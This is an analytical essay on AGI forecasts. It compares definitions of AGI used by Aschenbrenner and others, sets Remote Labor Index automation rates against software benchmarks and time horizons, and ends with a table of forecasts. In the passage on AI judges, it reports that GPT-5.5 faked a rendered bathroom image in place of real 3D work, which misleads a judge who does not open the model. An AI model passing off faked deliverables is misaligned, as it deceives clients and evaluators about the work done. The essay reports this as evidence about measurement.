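The panel's forecast of 2030 for an eight-hour software task already looks late, and an automated coder must do much more than that. During the survey, METR put the 80 percent time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at just over three hours. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the horizon would grow from three hours in May to eight by October, though METR has since moved to harder tasks. The panel has underestimated progress in programming before. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert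 predicted a score of 14 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from one calendar quarter.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI, which could automate 95 percent of US remote jobs, is fairly close to the panel's AGI. The project's forecasters give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert gives the panel's AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Differences over sales, cost and recognition might account for a few years of that gap. The rest is a real dispute about AI. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

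### Two meanings of AGI in one essay

A definition can also change within a single argument. Aschenbrenner's often-quoted forecast of AGI for 2027 applies the same date to two definitions. One is a system that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. The other is a system that can automate basically all cognitive jobs, which he explains as all jobs that people could do remotely.

Most of his argument about superintelligence depends only on an automated AI researcher, since his 100 million copies just have to be good at research. His later predictions about robotics and the wider economy don't require a general remote worker at the start either, because he expects automated researchers to solve those problems afterwards.

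His prediction of a "sonic boom" in commercial use needs the stronger sense of AGI, or something near it, because an AI that can only do AI research can't do a firm's payroll. Inferring from "AGI by 2027" that many office workers will lose their jobs around that date also needs the stronger sense. The money for chips is an intermediate case. AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly without either kind of AGI, so part of his commercial forecast requires much less capable AI than he described.

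The two senses also require different evidence. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, which is a claim about general ability and so has some bearing on all remote jobs. He also argues that many advances in AI were simple tweaks, but that applies only to AI research and gives no reason to expect that AI will automate a job like accounting.

A year from now, an AI company might have automated its researchers' work while its customers still employ people for most office work. Aschenbrenner's forecast of automated AI research, which his main argument depends on, would then have come true even though the forecast most readers remember, the drop-in remote worker, had not.

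### Finished projects as a check

Evidence about the stronger sense has to come from many kinds of remote work. The best-known test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, which counts whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects, selected from 550 collected from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the brief, the client's files, the professional's finished work, and the time and cost. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, along with realistic images of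 it in two colors of gold.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The index also counts the original price of each project an agent completes as "dollars earned", though no client pays the AI.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 projects out of 240. The agents often produced work of childlike or amateur quality, left parts out, or delivered corrupt or empty files. They did best at audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

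The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest score, 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Early reports, including one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave the top score as 16.1 percent. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had by then attempted only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test.

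Part of the rise comes from better conditions for the agents. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. In 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 every time, its attempts would cost about $950 per accepted project, more than the freelancers' average price. Actual spending was lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects would finish within it.

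Even the choice of judge changes the result. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the score from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to notice.

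### What software tests suggested at the time

Software benchmarks gave a very different impression of the same models. The last row uses a score from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

| Model | Result on software | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 2.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Time horizon of nearly 5 hours | 3.75 percent |
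| Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon of about 12 hours | 4.17 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 67 on a coding agent index | 15.8 percent |

The numbers in each row measure different things, so only the pattern is informative. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon grew about 2.5-fold, while the automation rate rose by one project. The 240 freelance projects have a median length of 11.5 hours. If METR's curve applied to them, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at least half the time on about half of them, but Opus 4.6 completed only 10.

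The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates on the projects it tested stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased. Models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast of remote work that extends METR's time horizons therefore relies on longer tasks being harder for AI, which this test doesn't show.

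The Remote Labor Index is still not a representative sample of remote jobs. It is weighted heavily toward design and media, where agents have to operate visual software, so it may understate how well they would do at ordinary office work. In other ways it is too easy. It leaves out customer service, tutoring and other work that involves dealing with clients, and it provides complete briefs, which employees rarely get. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on it and two similar tests would not imply that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

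Partial credit produces much higher scores. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models averaged 65 percent. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those models' successors and found that none met the standard for an employee.

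Some of the difference between such scores comes from what they count. If a client accepts a project only when it meets ten separate requirements, an AI that meets each one 69 percent of the time completes 2.5 percent of projects, assuming the failures are independent. At 83 percent, it completes about 16 percent. The same improvement is a 14-point gain in requirements met and a sixfold increase in projects completed.

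The forecast date also depends on the curve used to extrapolate the automation rate. If the rate kept doubling as fast as it did between October 2025 and July 2026, it would reach 100 percent in the spring of 2027. If it rose linearly instead, it would get there in about 2031. Neither date is reliable, because both are extrapolated from only two scores, measured under different conditions.

### The main forecasts side by side

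The last two columns of the table show whether each forecast's main conclusion would still hold, at roughly the same date, if its milestone were changed to an AI researcher or to a rising share of tasks.

| Forecast | Milestone and date | Needs wide adoption? | Holds for an AI researcher? | Holds for a task share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, on takeoff | AI that does an AI researcher's job, by 2027 | No | Yes, this is the milestone it needs | Partly, since research would speed up earlier and more gradually |
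| Aschenbrenner, on the sonic boom | Drop-in remote worker, by 2027 | Yes | No | No, because the value would arrive in steps |
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | No | Yes, a few months later | Partly, since partial automation already speeds up research |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | No | Yes | Mostly, since the evidence is a speedup from partial automation |
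| AI Futures Project, on TED-AI | AI that could do 95 percent of US remote jobs, 35 to 65 percent likely before 2028 | No | No, unless research skill carries over to other jobs | Only if the share is close to complete |
| Davidson | All cognitive tasks, median 2043 in the 2023 report | No, though revenue helps pay for training | Yes, with a separate estimate for AI research | Yes, it already uses one |
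| GATE | Growth above 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks, with no reliable date | Yes, and it assumes adoption is easy | No | Yes, it already uses one |
| Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | Yes, if revenue is the measure | Only if research is as hard to automate as other remote work | Partly, since revenue can rise long before the last task |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, 2047, or every occupation, 2116 | No | No | No, both require everything |
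| Forecasting Research Institute | All non-physical occupations, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | No, but the AI must be on sale and the panel must agree that it exists | No | Partly, since 90 percent of tasks is enough, but in every occupation |
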